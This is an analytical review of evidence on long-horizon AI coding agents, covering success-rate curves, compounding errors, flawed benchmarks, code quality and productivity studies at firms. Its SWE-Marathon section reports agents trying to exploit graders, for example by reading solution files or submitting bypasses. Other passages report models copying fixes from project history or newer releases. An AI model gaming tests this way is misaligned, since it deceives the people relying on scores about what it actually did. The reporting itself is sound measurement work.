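The curves differ most at the high success rates that much useful work requires. Under a constant hazard, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the lower bound METR gave for Claude Mythos Preview, would have a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes (16 hours × ln 0.99 / ln 0.5).

Now suppose the agent's 80% horizon is 3 hours and 6 minutes, instead of the 5 hours and 9 minutes that a constant hazard implies. METR's log-logistic curve gives a success rate of 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the task's length and h is the 50% horizon. The success rate is 80% when (t/h)^β is 1/4, so β is about 0.84. It is 99% when (t/h)^β is 1/99, which puts the 99% horizon at about 4 minutes. A Weibull curve through the same two points puts it at about 2 minutes.

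Both inputs are uncertain. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and Zhao cites an analysis in which accounting for differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length changed 80% horizons by about a factor of ten. The curves can also differ more than they do here. When Hamilton fitted each type to all of METR's data, the Weibull gave a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic did. Neither fitted the data clearly better, and Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". To measure 99% horizons directly, METR would need a great many attempts at short tasks, because an agent that fails once in a hundred attempts provides little evidence about its failures.

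To complete a full working day's task of eight hours 99% of the time, such an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 550 hours under a constant hazard, or about 1,840 hours under the log-logistic curve. Starting from 16 hours, that is 5.1 or 6.8 doublings, which would take 20 or 27 months if horizons doubled every four months, and 36 or 48 months if they doubled every seven. The timing depends more on the pace of improvement than on the choice between these two curves.

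This calculation assumes that the 99% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon, which nobody has measured. On METR's original tasks, the 80% and 50% horizons had almost the same doubling time, 213 and 212 days, but the rough fit to OpenAI's figures showed much slower growth at 80%. A 99% standard is also stricter than anything METR's human testers achieved, since they failed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. In a firm, an expert can usually ask questions, run the code and have a colleague look at it before anyone relies on it.

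### Whether earlier work makes later steps harder

On a long project, an agent builds on its own earlier work. If that work makes later steps harder, the agent will fail more often than we would expect from its success rate on separate steps. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a measure of this difference, called the horizon residual.

To calculate it, researchers divide a task into stages that they can check. They start the agent at each stage with all the earlier stages correctly done, and record its chance of passing, q. They multiply these chances to get the expected success on the whole task, then let the agent do the whole task by itself and compare:

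P(expected) = q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ

Γ = ln(P(expected) / P(observed))

Suppose a task consists of four repairs, and the agent completes each one 80% of the time when it starts from correct code. Its expected success rate on all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, the residual Γ is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.4. Ordinary accumulation of errors explains the fall from 80% to 41%, but something else must explain the fall from 41% to 10%. An agent that noticed and repaired its earlier mistakes might do better than 41%, which would make the residual negative.

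A positive residual could have several causes. The agent may have damaged the code, lost track of the goal or become distracted by a long record of its own work. The trouble may also have begun before the agent started to do worse than expected, since a bad decision in the first repair might cause no failure until the third. To find the cause, researchers have to change one thing at a time, for example by clearing the agent's record of earlier work while leaving the code as it is.

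Sinha and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on a very simple task. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models didn't need to plan or use outside knowledge, and they answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest got the first step right almost every time, but by the 15th turn even the best model in this test, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes.

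The models also became less accurate from turn to turn, so the simple formula, with its constant p, did not fit them. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the record of earlier answers with one that contained a chosen share of errors. With a perfect record, the models they had tested first were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that length alone does some harm. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at that point. But the more errors the researchers put into the record, the worse all of these models did. They call this effect self-conditioning and suggest it comes from training on next-token prediction, since a text with many mistakes is likely to continue with more.

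Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, but it disappeared in versions of the Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The training may have led them to favor the correct result over the likely continuation. It may also have helped that their earlier reasoning was no longer in their context and that they did not refer back to their earlier answers.

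Reasoning models could also do far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet added up 432. If GPT-5's risk of error was the same at every step, it made about one error in 10,000 steps, or 99.99% accuracy per step. This is evidence against the claim that language models must break down after a few dozen steps, although adding numbers from a list is much simpler than software work. The researchers consider success on this task necessary for long real-world work, but not sufficient.

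### Building on faulty code

A model doing the adding task can ignore earlier errors because they are only in the record of the conversation, but an agent on a software project has to work with them because they are in the code. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tested what difference this makes. The test uses 100 chains of real bugs, almost all with three bugs each, for a total of 304 bugs from 54 public Python projects. The bugs in a chain affect overlapping parts of the code and appear in the order the project's developers fixed them.

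Seven models tried to fix each bug starting either from code with the developers' own fixes for all the earlier bugs or from the code left by their own earlier attempts. On average they fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from the developers' code and 36.5% when they continued from their own. Later bugs in the chain were not harder. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fixed 61%, 70% and 76% of the first, second and third bugs when it started from the developers' code, but 63%, 41% and 28% when it continued from its own.

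Success on whole chains fell much less than success per bug. The models fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when working from the developers' code and in 17.0% when working from their own. Treating the first figure as the expected success gives a horizon residual of only about 0.16. An agent that had fixed all the earlier bugs was apparently almost as likely to fix the next one as an agent that started from the developers' code. The large fall in success per bug must therefore come mostly from chains in which the agent had already failed at least once.

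This is close to the assumption in LeCun's formula that one error ruins what follows, but the scoring may account for part of it. A fix counts only if the code passes all the tests for that bug, and the developers wrote those tests for a project that already contained the earlier fixes. An agent that missed the first bug may therefore fail the tests for the second even if its second fix is good.

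Jin and colleagues looked more closely at 663 failures on later bugs. In 318 of them, or 48%, the same system had succeeded when it started from the developers' code. Chance probably explains some of these cases, because an agent's results vary from one run to the next. Where the researchers could trace the failure to one shared file, the agent had changed too little in an earlier fix about nine times as often as it had changed too much. In the MONAI project, the developers had changed five files to fix a bug. The agent changed only the two named in the bug report, and a later test failed because the other changes were missing.

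An expert who knew the project might have seen that the three other files needed work. That would be an example of the judgement that Geerling and Skycak consider hard to teach. But some later tests depend on details that no earlier bug report mentioned and nobody could have inferred. The researchers think this problem affects a small share of the failures.

Giving the agents a record of their earlier work made almost no difference on average, raising success per bug from 36.5% to 36.9%, though GPT-5.5 improved from 42% to 47%. Shortening the record with automatic summaries was associated with a larger fall in success than leaving it complete. Better memory cannot help much if the agent doesn't know that the code is already wrong.

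*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on larger pieces of work. It divided the history of seven public projects, in five programming languages, into 98 milestones, each a set of related changes that make up one piece of functionality. A milestone changes 27 files on average. Agents scored over 80% when they started each milestone from the developers' code, but no more than 38% when they worked through a project building on their own code. On scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93% when starting from the developers' code and 21% when building on its own.

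These scores combine recall, the share of the required new tests that the code now passes, with precision, which is roughly the share of changed test results that are improvements. They are not the share of milestones that the agents completed. The average milestone has about 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones that should keep passing, so breaking even a small share of the old ones lowers the score sharply. An agent that passed 15 of the 17 new tests and broke 1% of the old ones would score about 33%. The best system passed every test on only 13% of milestones, and most of those came early in a project.

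The agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate throughout the projects, so they had not lost the ability to write code. But they broke working features faster than they repaired them. The agents that did worst edited the same files repeatedly without running tests. The best results came with a moderate amount of testing, so more was not always better.

Peng and colleagues point out that Deng and colleagues' figures cannot give a horizon residual, because nobody has combined the separate scores along the chains of milestones that depend on one another. The figures do show that agents are improving at continuous work. In the same software, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 26% and Opus 4.6, released about three months later, scored 36%. The share of milestones they completed rose from 6% to 12%. However, a single pair of models is too few to establish a trend, and both are now several generations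 old.

In both benchmarks, agents did much better when someone else had corrected the earlier work. A senior engineer does something similar for a junior by reviewing each change before the next one begins, although no reviewer catches everything. The 22-point gap in ChainSWE therefore roughly measures how much the agents of mid-2026 still gained from such checking. If later agents close the gap by repairing their own earlier fixes, they will have become more independent in a way that single-task tests cannot detect.

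## Whether code that passes its tests is expert code

ChainSWE and SWE-Milestone, like most coding benchmarks, count work as correct when it passes tests. Tests are easy to run and apply the same standard to every model, but they don't measure whether the code is readable and maintainable. A high score is therefore good evidence of expert code only if the tests are sound and the qualities they don't measure are improving as well.

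### From a bug report to a score

SWE-bench, which appeared in October 2023, tests language models on routine software maintenance. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 public Python projects, and each is based on a reported problem that the developers later fixed. In one, a user of SymPy, a program for algebra, reported that the function `nthroot_mod` missed a solution. This function should find every x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, those values should include x = 0, but the function left it out. With n = 5, a = 289 and p = 17, for example, both 0⁵ and 289 are divisible by 17, so 0 is a solution.

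The agent receives this report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to produce a patch, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark then runs tests that the agent never sees. Some failed on the old code and passed after the developers' own fix, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. The others passed both before and after the fix, so they check whether the patch breaks something else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

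In October 2023 the best model solved 1.96% of the tasks. OpenAI later had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a task. In August 2024 it published the 500 it considered sound as SWE-bench Verified. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0% on this smaller set, according to the leaderboards that Digital Applied (2026) compiled. Dropping the bad tasks explains little of the rise. Even if every early success had been among the 29% of tasks kept after the review, the 2023 score would have been only about 7%.

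### Faulty tests and remembered answers

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

The SymPy task is one of these. The developers fixed three reported problems in one change. The agent gets only one of the reports, but the tests cover all three, so models often added the missing solution correctly and still failed. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the developers' own solution. For example, a task from the Python code checker Pylint requires a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the report, so a patch that does the same job under another name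 fails.

The 59.4% applies to tasks that OpenAI chose because a strong model struggled with them. That is 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500, compared with Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed. If nobody could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%. A model that scores 95% fails only 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of them, even though the reviewers considered them extremely difficult or impossible. A good programmer might guess the name `get_annotation`, but a model may also have seen the answer in training.

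OpenAI found that this had happened with some tasks. It used GPT-5 to question three other models, and all three could reproduce parts of the benchmark. Given only a task's number and a fragment of the report, GPT-5.2 produced the exact lines that the developers of Django, a web toolkit, had added to their code. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from another project word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them included the fact that a later version of Django introduced the setting that the hidden tests required.

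Overly strict tests lower scores and remembered answers raise them, but there is no reason for the two errors to cancel. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, 20 of which have tests that only the developers' own fix can pass, and a model writes a good fix 60% of the time. If the model remembers none of the developers' fixes, it passes 60% of the 80 fair tasks and scores 48. If it remembers the fixes for a quarter of the tasks of each kind, it passes those 25 tasks and 60% of the remaining 60 fair ones, for a score of 61, which happens to be close to its true ability. A later model with the same programming ability that remembers half of the fixes scores 74.

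OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a second audit, in which an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the whole set was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

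A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI also counted tests weak enough to pass an incomplete fix, which was the engineers' main complaint about 9.4% of the tasks. Broken tests can raise scores as well as lower them.

Some agents passed the tests by looking up the answer. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, describes a study by Cursor, a code editor company. In 63% of its successful attempts at SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 had found the fix in the project's history or on the web. When Cursor blocked both routes, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Looked-up fixes had accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the model lost only 14, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix, whether by skill or from memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding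 test is broken* reports that the ratings company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because of such copying.

### Tasks that would take an expert weeks

SWE-bench fixes are often short, so even a perfect set of such tasks would be weak evidence of how well models handle large projects. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets 20 much larger tasks, estimated to take an expert 40 to 400 hours each. In one, the agent writes a C compiler in Rust, and 896 tests compare its results with those of an established compiler. In another, the agent builds a copy of Slack, the workplace chat service. The copy has to pass 143 automated tests, then a second agent tries it out through its user interface, and the lower of the two results counts.

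The researchers tested 13 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, with five attempts per task. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every combination passed less than 30% of its attempts. Attempts used a mean of 27.2 million tokens and a median of 7.6 million. The models wrote only about 0.5% of the tokens, and most of the rest was earlier material that the software sent back to the model at every step. Attempts that used more tokens did not pass more often. When attempts at the same task were ranked by token use, the fifth that used the fewest passed 11.3% of the time and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%.

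Scores this low don't necessarily mean there is a barrier. The log-logistic curve from the calculation of 99% horizons, with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.84, predicts success on about 32% of 40-hour tasks and 6% of 400-hour tasks, which is roughly what the best agents achieved here. The comparison is loose because the 16-hour horizon is for Claude Mythos Preview, which was not tested here, and the expert times are estimates. The agents also had only two to ten hours per task and were not told the limit. Timeouts made up 31% of the failures the researchers classified.

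Poor checking was even more common. In 524 of 526 classified failures, Desai and colleagues found signs that better testing might have exposed the fault before the agent submitted its work. They used GPT-5.5 to classify the failures, so the count may not be exact.

In 13.8% of attempts, the agent appeared to try to exploit the grader, for example by reading a solution file. In 10.2%, it submitted work containing a clear bypass. None of these 132 submissions passed, but with weaker defences they could have added ten points to the average score. The bypass rate varied widely between models and was 26.0% for GPT-5.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. These rates are minimums, because the audit could only find cheating that left a trace.

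An all-or-nothing score hides how far an agent got. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, gave partial credit on 46 long tasks in software, science, games and other fields. They divided each task into K subtasks, gave subtask k a score rₖ between 0 and 1 and a weight wₖ, and computed

R = Σ wₖrₖ / Σ wₖ

An agent passes a task if it scores at least 0.95, so one that completes four of five equally weighted subtasks and gets nowhere on the fifth fails with 0.8. Grok 4.5 did best of the 17 models, passing 28.3% of the tasks, or 19.6% when a pass required a perfect score. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 followed at 15.2%, and the average was 6.4%. Across all models there were 50 passes and 90 near misses, which scored from 0.75 to just below 0.95. Many agents could therefore do most of a task but not all of it, which again leaves someone to find and finish the missing part.

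These results also depend on the test conditions. Attempts had a 90-minute limit, and Li and colleagues adjusted the tasks until one strong model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, found them hard. A benchmark built this way will start with low scores however good the models are. Scores also depend on the software around the model. In *StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5's mean reward on five of the benchmark's software tasks rose from 0.427 to 0.576 with the addition of a system that made it keep records of its findings and unfinished work.

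Newer models do much better on shorter tasks. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs on a set of Ruby on Rails tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 75.3%, in the November 2026 update of the Kotlin project's benchmark for its programming language.

### What a maintainer would accept

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches to three projects in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers decide which changes go into a public project. A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to add a patch, and merging means accepting it. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches written by people, all of which the projects had accepted years earlier. They did not know who or what had written each patch.

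The maintainers would have merged 68% of the human patches, but only between a third and a half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. After adjusting for the human patches that maintainers also rejected, METR concluded that maintainers would turn down roughly half of the AI patches that pass. The maintainers rejected some patches for style or needless code. They rejected others for faults that tests are supposed to catch, because the patch did not solve the problem or broke something else.

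The human figure shows how much reviewers disagree, since the projects had once accepted all of those patches. It doesn't measure people's first attempts, because human contributors usually revise a patch after comments, whereas the agents had a single try. METR thinks better instructions and feedback could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out before the change Karpathy noticed in December 2025.

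Two newer benchmarks include this kind of judgement in the score. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, describes one in *Introducing FrontierCode*. A solution scores zero if it has any fault that would make a maintainer block it in review. On the 50 hardest of the 150 tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4%.

The other, Senior SWE-bench, requires solutions to be both correct and in good taste. In July 2026, Snorkel AI (2026), a data company, listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 30.5% and three newer models just above it, each of which solved 33 tasks. Only 13 tasks were solved by all three, while 55 were solved by at least one, so these models had different strengths or a good deal of luck. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding Leaderboards* later put Claude Opus 5.5 first with 39.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 36.8%. It left out five tasks because agents kept copying the fixes from newer published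 versions of the software.

### How code changes as an agent extends it

A poor design causes most of its problems later, when someone has to add to the program. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 problems whose requirements grow over three to eight stages, for 196 stages in all. In one, the agent writes a program that searches code, at first only in Python files. Later stages add other languages, searches by structure and automatic corrections. An agent that wrote the rules for Python into the core of the program will have to rewrite much of it.

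ChainSWE and SWE-Milestone use projects that people designed, but in this benchmark the agent has to build on its own earlier design. None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of stages. This standard is strict because it includes the tests from all earlier stages. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% when only the tests for new features were counted, and 66.8% when only the core tests were. The newest models had hardly improved on the strict figure. GPT-6 Astra reached 16.3%, or three more stages, on Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the same benchmark.

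Orlanski and colleagues also measured two qualities of the code itself. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion is the extent to which a program's complexity has piled up in a few overgrown functions. For each function f they computed

mass(f) = CC(f) · √SLOC(f)

where SLOC is the number of lines of code and CC is the cyclomatic complexity, which goes up by one with each `if` or loop. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has ten functions with a CC of 5 and 16 lines each, and one with a CC of 20 and 100 lines. The small functions have a combined mass of 200, the large one also has 200, and erosion is 0.5. If the agent puts every new feature into the large function until it has a CC of 40 and 225 lines, its mass is 600 and erosion is 0.75.

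On one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines in this way. The table compares code from successive models with 473 human-written Python projects.

| Code from | Stages with all tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
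| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5, told to avoid wasteful code | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Human projects | not applicable | 0.34 | 0.19 |

Human code also erodes, with erosion rising over time in 53% of the human projects, compared with 77% of the agents' attempts. The agents' code got worse about five times as fast, but that figure compares a whole new stage of an agent's work with a sampled change to a mature project, which may be tiny. The verbosity measure is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the researchers based many of its patterns on wasteful code that agents had written. The erosion measure doesn't have this problem, and the agents' average erosion was twice the human average.

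The row for GPT-5.5 with extra instructions is the most surprising. When Orlanski and colleagues listed the bad habits to avoid, the model wrote code with less erosion than the average human project and almost as little verbosity. The model could already write tidier code but didn't do so by default. But the instructions also lowered the share of stages that passed every test from 14.8% to 9.2%. With the instructions, code usually started out cleaner but then deteriorated at much the same rate as without them.

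### Inputs that nobody tried

Ordinary tests are a particularly poor guide to security because they cover the inputs a programmer thought of, and an attacker looks for others. One of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified comes from this kind of oversight in human-written code. Django checked new usernames against a pattern ending in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a line break at the end of the text. Tests with normal names or obviously bad ones would not have revealed the fault, but someone could have registered a name that looked identical to another user's and ended in an invisible line break. The fix was to replace `$` with `\Z`.

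Agents are not yet good at looking for such cases unprompted. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu reports that everyone he has talked to who cares about testing thinks models write poor tests by default. A compiler engineer he quotes calls models "painfully bad" at the adversarial guessing that finds real bugs. Models do much better with close direction, and Luu has kept finding bugs with them, including security flaws, with no known false alarms. These are practitioners' impressions of how well models look for flaws, and they don't show how often the models' own code contains them. SlopCodeBench offers slightly more direct evidence of that because it tests how programs handle errors. The pass rate on those tests fell from 80.1% at the first stage to 62.2% at the last.

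Better tests can catch far more bugs than the usual ones. Luu spent a decade at Centaur, a small chip design company that did not review code by default. About 1,000 machines ran tests around the clock, most of them newly generated at random, and the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. So code that passes demanding enough tests can come close to expert work in correctness. But Centaur had about as many test engineers as designers, and no amount of testing shows whether a stranger could follow the code.

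### A lasting gap or a delay

Code quality might stay behind test scores permanently, or it might follow them a year or two later. METR's study offers slight support for a lasting gap. The share of patches that maintainers would merge grew 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests, with a standard error of 5.5. When only the best models of their time were counted, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a lasting gap. There were also signs that quality was catching up, since it accounted for most of the improvement between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

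In the SlopCodeBench table, the erosion score of OpenAI's models improved from 0.73 to 0.49 over four releases, while that of Anthropic's models worsened from 0.70 to 0.76 over three. Quality therefore probably depends on what a company trains for, since both scores should have improved if quality came automatically with greater ability, and neither should have if models could not learn it. People in the field told Luu much the same about testing, saying that models get better at whatever someone has built a training environment for. If so, the gap in any particular quality would last until someone can grade that quality reliably, and then shrink.

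Code quality is hard to grade. A company could reward agents for low erosion, which a program can compute, but an agent could then split a function with a cyclomatic complexity of 20 into two with a complexity of 10. Neither function would count towards erosion, and the code may be no easier to read. Maintainers are harder to fool, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree.

Repeating METR's study with the models of late 2026 would help decide between the two readings. Scores on the Verified set have little room left to rise, so any further progress should show up in what maintainers accept. If maintainers would merge about 68% of the AI patches that pass the tests, the same rate as for human patches in the original study, quality will have caught up on small fixes. If they still reject half, the delay is already longer than a year. The patches would have to address new bug reports,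 because a model that had memorized the developers' own fix for an old bug could reproduce it, and maintainers would accept it.

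## What coding agents change in working projects and firms

Most of the work on a software product goes beyond writing a patch that a maintainer will accept. Someone at the firm also has to decide what to build, review the code, release it and deal with faults. If agents write expert-level code, firms that adopt them should finish more software, unless something other than coding holds them back. If the code is junior-level, firms should get more of it but lose much of the benefit to checking and repairs.

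In a 2025 randomized trial by METR, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, although, as Dubach points out, they believed it had made them 20% faster. The trial tested the tools of early 2025, so it is now mainly useful as a warning against relying on programmers' own impressions of their speed. METR later credited AI with most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's models, but also found that maintainers would reject many AI patches that pass their tests.

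### More code at 718 firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work. The data cover about 300 million events, such as code changes, completed tasks and meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026. Chen and Stratton estimated separate effects for assistants, which suggest code as a programmer types or answer questions in a chat window, and agents, which do longer tasks with less supervision.

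Chen and Stratton used a staggered difference-in-differences design because firms that buy AI tools early may already be growing faster than others, which would make a direct comparison misleading. They measured how much a firm's output changed after it adopted a tool, then subtracted the change over the same months at firms that had not adopted it. Suppose a firm goes from 100 pull requests a month to 130 after adopting agents, while firms without agents go from 100 to 107. The estimated effect is 23 pull requests a month, because seven of the extra 30 would probably have come anyway. The design is staggered because firms adopt at different times, which makes it less likely that one outside event explains the result.

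The method assumes that firms that adopted agents would otherwise have followed the same path as the other firms. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilots take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that seem unrelated to growth. The assumption would fail if, for example, many firms reorganized their teams in the same month they introduced agents.

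| Measure | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits (saved code changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | small rise, not significant | small rise, not significant |

The last row counts tasks whose code had gone into use, and whole features or projects. For agents, the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12% in this output, so at most about half of the increase in pull requests reached finished work, and possibly none did. Chen and Stratton also predicted how long each task would take an engineer, and found no sign that firms were finishing larger tasks instead of more of them.

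The researchers trace the loss to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. The estimates show no significant effect on employment, but those for engineers alone are too imprecise to exclude a fall of up to 13.8%.

These figures probably understate agents' effect on the people who use them, because a firm counts as an adopter even if many of its engineers don't use agents. The data also end only four months after Karpathy noticed the jump in agents' abilities, so most of the data cover weaker agents.

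### A firm that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a single software company further into the period of stronger agents. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so the researchers regard its results as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

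A study by He and colleagues covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of this growth may have had causes other than AI. When the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone, their main estimate was that AI use multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose about 12% when developers started using AI, and rose further as they used it more. Two stricter methods gave gains of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, though these methods attribute the steep rise of early 2026 to general changes over time rather than to AI.

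The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so people apparently did not split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, though a target of this kind encourages that. New features roughly doubled and bug fixes rose 2.6 times. The growth in fixes is ambiguous because the researchers could not tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code.

The gain was much the same for junior and senior engineers, but it depended heavily on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% could be due to chance. The company's older code includes a core that dates from 2012. The smaller gain in older code fits Geerling and Skycak's argument, because an old system contains many decisions whose reasons nobody wrote down. However, the newer repositories also use more modern technology, which may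 suit agents better.

The study cannot show whether better models are closing this gap, because each of Anthropic's three important model releases during the period coincided with a general rise in use. When He and colleagues tested an imaginary release in August 2025, a month without a real one, they found an equally large effect.

The extra output was also expensive. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests rose to 1.7 times their earlier level. Spending per pull request therefore grew more than tenfold.

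Reviewers could not keep up with the company's pull requests, which more than tripled while the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is the largest of these studies by number of outside projects and covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It pairs each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when unrecorded AI use was less common. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

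| Measure | Multiple of the level without these tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits, the study's main measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more code is a poor replacement for human work at the next stage. If the two inputs have equal weight, a standard formula with this elasticity is

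Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code, H is human effort, Y is the output of the stage, and all three start at 1. If H stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by about 26%, and no further increase in code would raise it noticeably more.

The equal weights are only an illustration, but the formula shows how very productive agents could have a small effect on finished software. It does not show that human capacity is the whole cause. Lines of code would also rise far more than releases if much of the extra code were padding or soon needed replacing, and Demirer and colleagues had no direct measure of quality. Counting releases also misses growth in what each one contains. A team that releases monthly will still have twelve releases a year if each contains twice as much.

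The number of new applications rose in three of four large marketplaces and changed little in the fourth, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of them. The share of new applications with hardly any users grew. Those applications may be poor products, or people may need more time to find them.

Demirer and colleagues' estimates are much larger than Chen and Stratton's, partly because they measure developers who chose to adopt the tools, while Chen and Stratton average over whole firms. Both find that the gains shrink before the software is finished. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* describes a similar pattern in 28 million automated build-and-test runs at CircleCI, with a lot of activity on code in progress but a flat or falling flow of changes into projects' main versions.

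### What a review bottleneck shows

Reviews may take longer because agents write code that needs more correction, because firms have too few reviewers for the extra volume, or both. Review time alone cannot distinguish these causes. In the simplest model of a queue, where work arrives at random and reviews vary randomly in length, the average time from submission to the end of review is

T = 1 / (c − a)

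where c is the number of pull requests that reviewers can handle in a week and a is the number that arrive. If c is 100 and a rises from 75 to 90, T rises from 1/25 to 1/10 of a week, or from 1.6 to 4 hours of a 40-hour week. A 20% rise in volume makes review take two and a half times as long, even though the code is no worse.

How often reviewers ask for changes is a better indicator of code quality than how long review takes, because a longer queue can delay sound code too. Chen and Stratton found that more changes needed revision after firms adopted agents, which suggests weaker code. A study by He and colleagues found no such effect. They compared pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-authored with others by the same person in the same month, adjusting for size, and both kinds went through about the same number of review rounds. The AI-authored ones took about 20% longer from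 the first human review to merging, however, and drew about 9% more comments. The researchers attribute the delay to overstretched reviewers.

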